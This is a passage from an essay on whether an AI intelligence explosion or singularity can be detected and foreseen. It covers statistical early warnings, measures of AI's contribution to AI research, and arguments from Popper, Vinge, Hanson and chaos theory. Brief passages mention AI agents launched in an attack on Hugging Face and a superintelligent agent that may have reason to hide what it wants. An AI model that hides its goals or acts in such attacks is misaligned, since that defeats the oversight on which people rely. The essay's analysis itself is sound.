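In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined this method, using the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north as their main example. They concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times in the Earth system from historical data. The assumed model may be wrong, and a single temperature record may not represent the whole system. Older measurements are also sparse, and how researchers fill the gaps can change the variance.

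The method has had successes with ancient climates. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports that the record in Pacific sediments gives an excellent prediction of the end of the "greenhouse" Earth, about 34 million years ago. However, the researchers already knew that a transition had happened, and a test on known transitions cannot show how often the same signals appear when no transition follows.

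Some transitions give no such warning. A large enough shock can throw a system out of its normal state while λ is still high. Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up, even when the same change would have been harmless if slower. *Extreme sensitivity and climate tipping points* (2019) calls this rate-induced tipping. False alarms are possible too, because variance also rises when the shocks get bigger.

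Clear thresholds are hard to find in real ecosystems. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which small changes in conditions rarely produced a detectable threshold response. Most of the evidence for ecological tipping points comes from models.

### Whether the theory applies to societies

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) points out that the phrase "tipping point" came from observations of abrupt social change. Researchers have since applied the mathematics to financial markets too. But the theory requires a normal state to which the system returns. Economies tend to return to their usual growth rate after a recession, while AI capability has no normal level. Societies also react to warnings. If investors believed an early-warning signal, they would change their behaviour at once, and data from before and after the signal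 would no longer be comparable.

A version of the theory may apply to recursive self-improvement, which becomes an explosion if *k*, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, exceeds 1. While *k* is below 1, the effect of a breakthrough is multiplied by *k* in every round, so it fades. The effect halves in one round if *k* is 0.5, but takes between six and seven rounds to halve if *k* is 0.9. Bursts of progress that lasted longer and longer would therefore be a warning that *k* was approaching 1.

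Estimating *k* takes a lot of data. An estimate from n rounds has a standard error of roughly √((1 − k²)/n). If *k* is 0.9 and there are 20 rounds of data, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 1.05. If each round takes three months, 20 rounds take five years, and *k* would probably change in that time.

### Measuring AI's part in AI research

Researchers can also measure the feedback loop directly by estimating how much AI contributes to AI research. Each available measure needs a threshold to count as a warning.

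METR's task length is the best-known measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of problems, ranging from ones that take a person a second to ones that take an expert eight hours. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year. The threshold would be the task length at which AI systems could run research projects without people. Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of that length for a superhuman coder, six weeks and ten years, differ 80-fold, but at tenfold growth a year AI systems would get from one to the other in 23 months. METR would struggle to confirm that an AI system had crossed either threshold, because the scale depends on timing people, and nobody can quickly time a person on a ten-year project.

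OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks unaided. In its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. These gains are large, but if a project has ten tasks and one failure ruins it, an agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks will finish only about one project in 2,400. To finish nine projects in ten, it would need to succeed at 99 percent of tasks.

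The average also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the work coding the systems that serve models to users. If researchers delegated more monitoring and less coding, the average would rise without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that such shifts may explain part of the gain.

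Full automation would be a late threshold, because people can correct an agent's mistakes and still work much faster than before. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

Measuring that acceleration is difficult, partly because more output does not mean proportionally faster research. In July METR (2026) calculated how much an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would increase researchers' productivity. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives a multiplier of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The multiplier is between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code, and it would be lower still if AI simply writes longer programs.

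Workers' own estimates are even less consistent. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that typical respondents thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Controlled experiments should be more reliable, but many developers now run several agents at once, which METR (2026) notes complicates any measure based on time per task.

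For an explosion, the most relevant quantity is the return to research. In the model that Ord discusses, progress runs away if λ, the benefit of adding researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find (this λ is unrelated to recovery rates). In a period of steady growth, λ/β equals the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 12 months while research effort doubles every 9, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, and AI researchers alone could not sustain the acceleration. If effort doubles every 15 months instead, the ratio is 1.25 and they could.

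Economists and engineers disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and they show that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from useless to superhuman within a few years. Neither argument establishes the ratio. "Research effort" includes both people and the computing power for experiments, and the estimate depends heavily on how an economist combines them. Ord adds that the model tracks only how cheaply a company can run AI researchers. A ratio above 1 would mean a rapidly growing workforce, but not necessarily a more intelligent one.

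### A threshold that a company set in advance

Anthropic avoided some of these problems by choosing a line beforehand. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it did not believe it had reached the line.

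METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of the threshold, and the range around it extends to both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a separate analysis from the company. So even with a numerical threshold, chosen in advance and tested by outside investigators, people could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

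People outside Anthropic could hardly have seen the change. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden step and no change in the underlying pace. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic has not released. McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company redacted the causes of the speed-up partly because they would show others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means that companies have the most reason to keep the best warning signs secret.

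A similar measure at OpenAI moved much less. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that the company's version of a capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year in an outside estimate that starts in late 2024. The two companies may really differ, or the indexes may not be comparable.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no signal would ever bring agreement that advanced AI was close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups, because each saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without embarrassment, since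 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that there will be no signal everyone accepts as a warning that such AI is near, because sceptics can always point to something that machines still cannot do. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may think it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

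Katja Grace replied in 2021 that this overstates the effect of real fire alarms. People often ignore alarms, and they often respond to fires without hearing one. Societies have also come to take other dangers seriously through argument and accumulating evidence, without a single event settling the question.

The events of 2026 give each of them some support. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. This fits Grace's account, since serious people said in public that the danger was real and kept their reputations. But President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the call. Marcus dismissed the attack as a drill, because a person at OpenAI had launched the agents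 and ordinary safeguards would have stopped them. A warning that moves most of the leading laboratories is useful even if it does not convince everyone, though Yudkowsky was right that people could look at the same event and disagree about whether it showed a real danger.

### How long a change of trend takes to show

Even when everyone trusts the data, a change in a noisy trend takes time to become visible. Suppose an economy has grown by 3 percent a year on average, with typical yearly variation of 1.5 percentage points, and growth then rises permanently to 4.5 percent. After n years, the average of the new growth rates has a standard error of 1.5/√n. Statisticians usually treat a difference as real once it reaches two standard errors, which gives

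years needed = (2 × yearly variation / change in growth)²

In this example, the answer is (2 × 1.5 / 1.5)², or four years.

| Growth rises from 3 percent to | Years until the rise equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 36 |
| 4 percent | 9 |
| 4.5 percent | 4 |
| 6 percent | 1 |

Four years is optimistic. Luck is as likely to hide part of the rise as to exaggerate it, so the chance of detecting it by then is only about even. Raising the chance to five in six takes nine years. The formula also assumes good and bad years come independently. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, the four years become about seven. Finally, the formula assumes economists know when the change began. In practice they have to search for the date, and a search through many dates will turn up some large differences by chance.

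A task length that grows tenfold a year increases ten-thousandfold in four years. A sharp change would be obvious much sooner, since people would notice growth of 20 percent a year without statistics. The delay in noticing matters most if the change starts gradually, which is also when a government would have the most time to respond.

Data on AI arrive more often than national accounts do, but changes in the pace of AI progress have also been recognized late. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested which curves best predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic came out 13 months after the date it gives for the change.

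Estimating the size of a recent change is even harder than detecting it. In April, Anthropic calculated how much faster its own index was rising. The pace had increased by a factor of 1.9 if the break came with its model Opus 4.5, or by a factor of 4.3 if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. The second estimate is based on very few models.

Growth in a total can also appear to accelerate when the growth rates of its parts have not changed. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year throughout, and Anthropic about 10 times. If one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and triples it every year, and another starts with 10 percent and multiplies it by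 ten every year, their total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore thought the real test was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

### A boundary without a marker

Writers on the singularity often compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is the boundary of the region from which no light will ever reach a distant observer. Because this definition covers all future time, an observer would have to know the whole future, including what will fall into the black hole later, to know whether a place is inside. When a large shell of matter collapses, the horizon starts at the centre and spreads outwards through empty space before the shell gets there. An astronaut in that space could already be unable to escape while her instruments showed nothing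 unusual.

The comparison works well for a point of no return. Whether people lost control of AI on a particular day depends on what they could still have done afterwards, so no measurement made on that day can settle it. The comparison also works for the start of an intelligence explosion. Historians may say that the explosion began in October 2025 if AI progress keeps speeding up, but if it levels off in 2027, they will remember a year or two of fast progress, even though the measurements from October 2025 are the same in both cases. Vinge allowed in his 2005 talk that the exact beginning and end of a slow transition might be a matter of debate.

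The black hole analogy works less well for Vinge's own definition. People can investigate whether greater-than-human intelligence is driving progress by looking at who is doing the research. Forecasters can also check whether the predictions of models of human affairs have started to go wrong. Both tests are slow and imprecise, but they rely on evidence that exists at the time. And although nothing comes back from inside a black hole, people who live through a singularity could compare what they see with their old records, provided they survive and can still make sense of what they see.

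### Claims that the point has passed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. If he meant "event horizon" as a physicist would, he could not have known that humanity had passed it. He had evidence that AI was improving quickly and helping researchers, but whether that was the start of a takeoff depended on what happened in the following years.

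On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. Two days later, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk did not say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots could not do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

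LeCun's examples count strongly against superintelligence, meaning AI that is far above people at nearly everything. They count much less against a singularity, because an AI system could take over AI research without being able to drive. The proof Musk cites is one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, but a system could produce it and still depend on people to decide what AI research to do next.

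In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes a test that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in September. Aaronson imagined sending the recent news back twenty years and asking whether his younger self would have called it the beginning of a singularity. He was sure he would have, and concluded that the singularity had started, though very unevenly. The test stops people from raising their standard each time a machine meets it, but it assumes the original standard was right. Many people once thought, wrongly, that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion.

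Others judge by everyday life. Freddie deBoer argued in April, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, that the great transformation happened between about 1870 and 1970. In 1900, 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 the figure was about 20, and now it is just under 6, so most of the improvement came before the digital age. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a singularity has already transformed ordinary life, but it cannot show whether one has started, because the first effects would probably appear in laboratories long before they reached hospitals.

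The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, likewise contrasts rapid progress in computing with slow progress elsewhere. In October he reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, so most of the argument is older than the systems in dispute. The reprint's subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power because both are always twenty years away. The review's observation that Americans spend more time in their cars than a generation earlier is a useful reminder that a technological revolution can be narrow, but it has no bearing on whether AI is now speeding up AI research.

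Quiggin's second essay, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), focuses on something people can measure, the elasticity of demand for computing, which is how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. At 1.5 they spend 41 percent more, and computing takes over a growing share of the economy if the price keeps falling, while at 0.5 they spend 29 percent less. For decades the figure has been close to 1. In late November, Quiggin thought that a limited transformation, affecting fields such as coding and mathematics, looked slightly more plausible than a takeover of the economy, but that nobody could be sure.

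We can also put a rough number on Vinge's definition. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If the company is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, which is a little under 40 percent of current progress. AI would account for more than half once it more than doubled the old pace by itself. The division is artificial, since people and machines work together and neither would get as far alone, but it suggests that in October AI was a major force in Anthropic's research, though not yet the main one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

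The evidence is much clearer for the other part of the definition, which is about models of human affairs. Employers still need workers, and wages still provide most people's income. So far, the pension trustees could account for the effects of AI by changing the inputs to their model.

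## Is there a reason in principle why what follows cannot be foreseen?

Vinge expected current models to fail once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. According to the event horizon thesis, nobody can work out beforehand what should replace them.

Foresight can have an abrupt limit, beyond which even a skilled forecaster does no better than blind guessing. It can also decline gradually, so that forecasts get steadily worse with distance, though large developments can be predicted further ahead than small ones and better tools help. The event horizon thesis requires an abrupt limit at the creation of superhuman intelligence. It isn't supported if forecasts merely fail some decades ahead of whoever makes them, since that was as true in 1826 as it is now.

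### Knowing today what people will discover tomorrow

The oldest argument for such a limit has nothing to do with machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked Marx and others who believed they had found laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out his reasoning, which begins:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
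2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Forecasts also add to what people know. As McDonough points out, capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to avert the revolution he predicted. A published forecast about AI could fail in the same way.

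The second premise is the crucial one. Popper argued for it by saying that anyone who knew the content of a future discovery would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one. The blogger naimisha_forest notes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* that the proof was published only in 1982. Popper described it as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. For example, a machine that could work out its own answer to a problem ahead of time would already have solved the problem.

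Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If future knowledge means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. That doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, just as telling students they can't answer questions they don't know the answers to doesn't show that the exam contains any. The objection is logically correct but barely weakens the argument, because the long record of unexpected discoveries is good evidence that more will come.

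More importantly, people can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. The same essay mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build it. For 167 years, mathematicians could state exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish, but none could write one down. Popper's premise rules out foreseeing the idea itself and anything that depends on its details, but people can still predict that a discovery of a given kind will come, on the grounds that many people are looking for it, similar searches have succeeded, and no known law of nature forbids it.

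Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence is a prediction of this kind. If Popper's argument ruled out all such predictions, it would rule out Vinge's too, and we would have no reason to expect a wall.

Popper also allowed conditional predictions, which take the form "if X happens, Y will follow". On his view, an actuary can say what would happen to payroll taxes if machines did most of the work, without knowing how the machines would function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought unconditional long-range predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system is close enough to this for astronomers to predict eclipses, but a modern society isn't. He also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them, and the population forecasters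 of 1960 were relying on a trend.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger version of the argument. In his interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900, when radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew that it could provide power. If this forecaster had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that it would largely replace fossil fuels by mid-century and so prevent global warming. To avoid that mistake, they would also have had to foresee an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power. So even someone who correctly predicts a discovery may know little about its effects.

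Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which does not. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they understand the orbits. But in a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch says that no good explanation can supply even a probability where new knowledge will significantly affect the outcome.

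That rule is too general. Drug research creates new knowledge, and nobody knows beforehand which compounds will work. Yet roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. Investors use that figure, which is sensible because thousands of drugs have gone through much the same process. The creation of superhuman intelligence has no such record, so Deutsch's warning about probabilities is much more convincing there than for drugs.

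Popper and Deutsch establish that every society that makes discoveries is limited in how well it can foresee its future, and that the limit is slight only where people discover little. Deutsch accepts that members of an unchanging society could predict their descendants' lives quite well, until something destroyed the society. Neither argument depends on whether the discoverer is a person or a machine, but the pace of discovery matters. If AI made research ten times faster, a pension projection to 2100 would have to cover about 740 years of discovery at today's pace.

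### Predicting a mind by matching it

A second argument, which the online forum LessWrong gives for the event horizon thesis, puts the limit exactly where Vinge put it:

1. Anyone who could predict everything a superior mind would do could do the same things, and so would be its equal.
2. People are not its equals.
3. Therefore, people cannot predict what it will do.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, a child can learn the best reply to every position, and a superintelligence could not find a better one.

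Chess is complicated enough that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves unaided. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that they could have worked out each move by following the program's instructions with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need 380 years to reproduce one second of its search, so the forecast would come too late to be useful.

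The argument therefore applies to moves but not to results. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't say where it would put its knight, but they knew it would try to win and could be confident that it would beat most opponents. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which someone is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will achieve.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the opponent's own probabilities. The opponent then has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

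The opponent should also react differently to a surprise. A move that looked unlikely is probably good for a reason the opponent missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. So the opponent's confidence about the result comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses, since their beliefs about individual moves are the same in both cases. They can hold the same beliefs about the moves and different beliefs about the result only because they can't calculate where every sequence of moves leads.

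Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the result. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76 percent, which rises to 91 percent at 400 points and 99 percent at 800. As the gap widens, it becomes easier to predict who will win, even though the weaker player becomes less able to predict the stronger one's moves.

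This answer works only if the goal is known. Deep Blue's programmers gave it one, but people may not know a superintelligence's goal. In 1998 Hanson offered one of his papers as proof that it was possible to derive mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Dan Clemmensen (1998) thought the paper was well reasoned, but objected that its assumptions about the superintelligence's structure and motives, though reasonable, were unsupported.

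Observers can sometimes infer a goal from what an agent has already brought about. According to Arbital, they may also recognise a strategy even when the goal is obscure. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Such guesses are weaker than the programmers' knowledge, especially if the agent has reason to hide what it wants.

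Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what the world will look like once the agent achieves it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate. But if a superintelligence had the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, people might have no idea what arrangement of matter would achieve that, as Bostrom noted in 1998. Knowing the goal also doesn't tell people what will happen to everything outside that goal. These side effects, which a chess game doesn't have, could matter most to people living alongside a superintelligence.

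People must also be confident that the agent can reach its goal. Deep Blue played a game with fixed rules and had a record of results. A superintelligence might attempt things nobody had tried, some of which might be impossible, and it might have rivals. When two equally strong programs play, d is 0 and each has an expected score of 50 percent, so knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help predict which will. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can make firm forecasts only when they know an agent's goal and that agent is much stronger than whatever stands in its way.

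The argument from intelligence therefore shows only that people cannot foresee a superior mind's exact methods. How much of the outcome they can foresee depends on what they know about its goals and its strength.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge's favourite analogy concerns things that people could not understand even after they had happened. In remarks included in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge imagines using a time machine to bring Mark Twain to 1997. Someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

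Popper's argument applies to Twain, who couldn't have foreseen 1997 but could have learned about it on arrival, whereas a goldfish couldn't learn about it even then. If Vinge is right, better forecasting methods won't help, because people would not understand even a correct forecast. But this depends on the premise that superhuman minds would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond goldfish, which the analogy assumes without support.

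In his own comment for the 1998 discussion, Hanson denied that minds form a single ladder on which each creature is baffling to those well below it. He thought that whether one mind can understand another depends on whether it can handle abstract ideas at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish seem incapable of abstraction. Humans acquired it along with general language, and the theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones.

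Computers have a threshold of this kind. A pocket calculator can do only the sums its makers built into it. A general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. A faster machine finishes sooner but can't run any additional programs. If understanding has a similar threshold, humans crossed it long ago, and superhuman minds would be further past it.

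Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that any subject would be closed to people forever, but it doesn't show that they could keep up. A program that runs in a day on one computer would take about 2,700 years on a computer a million times slower. If superhuman research were that much faster than human research, people could in principle understand any one result but would fall further behind every day.

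People already live with a milder version of this problem. Damien Sullivan, whose message appears alongside one by the programmer Hal Finney (1998), had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Groups of people do, as Hanson also stressed. Passengers who know almost nothing about the plane can still correctly predict that it will get them to their destination.

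Finney questioned the analogy by asking whether insects are really so bad at predicting people. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and Finney proposed judging that model on its own terms. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sound, since some humans try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what human life is about. By the same reasoning, people might predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that they can describe in their own terms, without understanding most of what such minds think.

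This is a fair correction to the claim that insects know nothing about humans, but it is less reassuring than Finney suggests, because the insects he mentions are the ones that did well. A butterfly that dodges a hand cannot foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow, which matters more to its species. Moths' instincts worked for millions of years, until people began lighting lamps at night. Insects can predict some of the human behaviour that affects them, but not always the part that matters most. People have one great advantage over insects here, since they can notice that a prediction has failed and revise it within a lifetime.

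Vinge softened his position in the 1998 exchange. By 7 September he had persuaded Hanson that he did not literally mean "unknowable", and Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence would plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. He added that this did not restrict what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson gave up in frustration, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

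Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson's point about general cognition. He had also come to find a less extreme picture of superhumanity plausible, in which a mind's lower levels coordinated vast amounts of information but the part that made decisions was not much deeper than a human's. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. But his own intuition still favoured the strong claim. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he used the goldfish comparison again and placed himself more firmly on the event horizon side than most people.

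The goldfish comparison, if it held, would prove that some developments will always be beyond human understanding, but neither Vinge nor anyone else in the exchange showed that it does. He could defend the weaker claim that people can't see clearly what is coming but can eventually understand it. This limit would still be more severe than Popper's, because people might need years to understand some discoveries after seeing them.

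### Limits on superhuman forecasters

The arguments so far concern what people can't predict, whereas chaos theory describes things that nobody can predict, however intelligent. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different results.

AI Impacts uses the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, has grown by a factor of 5¹² (244 million) to more than two centimetres. That is about the size of the disks, so the forecaster no longer knows which one the ball will hit next. Because the ball's position can't be measured more finely than an atom, nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces.

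In general, if the error multiplies by m at every step, then

steps ahead = log(largest tolerable error / initial error) / log(m)

Because of the logarithm, even a large gain in precision extends a forecast only slightly. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a position x that changes once a second. Each new value is the old one squared, minus 1.9. The rule involves no chance, so a forecaster who knew the starting position exactly could predict x for ever.

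| Error in the starting position | Time until the forecast is off by more than 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about one atom | 49 seconds |
| 10⁻¹⁶ metres | 74 seconds |
| 10⁻³⁵ metres, the limit of possible measurement | about 154 seconds |

Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by 25 seconds. A forecaster who measured at the physical limit, trillions of times more precisely still, could predict only about three times as far ahead as one who measured to the width of an atom.

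Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that some abilities have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In their everyday example, weather simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the place's historical climate. Research cited in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* puts the final limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, whatever data the forecaster has.

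This is a real limit on detailed forecasts of a chaotic system, but it has no connection with the singularity. It existed before anyone thought of building intelligent machines, and it would apply to their forecasts too.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but everyone knows that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, x in the example always stays between −2 and 2. Heninger and Johnson warn that some chaotic systems are harder to predict than this. Their averages may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. If history is like that, the world after the singularity could depend on small events shortly before it, such as which laboratory finished a project first. The best possible forecast would then be a list of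 patterns with rough odds.

Computation also limits how far ahead one can plan, because the possibilities multiply with every step. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A millionfold increase in computing lets it look fewer than four moves further. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports a test of the chess program Stockfish on 100 positions. Once the program was examining about half a million possible positions, doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5 percent of the time.

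The paper infers that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Its own evidence suggests otherwise. It estimates that a player who found a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. It also mentions that the program AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluated them more accurately. Brute-force search does have limits, but a more intelligent system can search in a better way.

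Superhuman planners could also avoid depending on forecasts they can't make. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, but denies that it would stop one from outsmarting humanity. In the forum discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader suggests that a system asked for plans would produce plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events. An aircraft's autopilot gets the plane to its destination without forecasting each gust of wind, by correcting the course afterwards.

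This kind of control also makes the future easier for onlookers to predict. The temperature in a house with a thermostat is easier to predict than the temperature outside. A superintelligence with a known goal and enough power might likewise make parts of the world more predictable.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's discussion, preferred the term "concept horizon" to "singularity" because a concept horizon, like Sandberg's prediction horizon, depends on the observer. He thought most people had already reached theirs, because they could no longer follow how their civilisation was developing. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records a similar suggestion, that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted today's life of phones and constant connection.

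den Otter (1998) quotes a message from Michael Lorrey, who argued that people's intelligence will grow as they approach the singularity, and with it their ability to imagine what lies ahead. Lorrey concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it.

That conclusion assumes that foresight improves at least as fast as events speed up. Suppose people can usefully foresee 20 years of change at today's pace. If better tools double this to 40 years' worth of change, but AI makes change happen five times as fast, people will see only eight years ahead. To still see 20 years ahead, they would need tools that let them foresee five times as much change as they can now. That would be hard in chaotic systems, where every tenfold gain in precision adds only the same fixed amount of foresight. Better tools may help more in other parts of human affairs.

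Much of the improvement would have to come from AI forecasters, which are now almost as accurate as the best human ones on questions about the next few months. A superhuman forecaster would still have limits. On Popper's argument, it couldn't predict its own discoveries, and Arbital points out that an agent designing a more capable successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Each generation of machines would predict further ahead than people can, but would be unsure about the next generation in much the way that people are unsure about the first.

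People could still use the machines' forecasts without following all of the reasoning. But they would need good reason to believe that the machines' goal was to tell them the truth. Deep Blue's programmers had this kind of assurance about its goal because they had written the goal into the program themselves.

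## What can be predicted about the world after the change?

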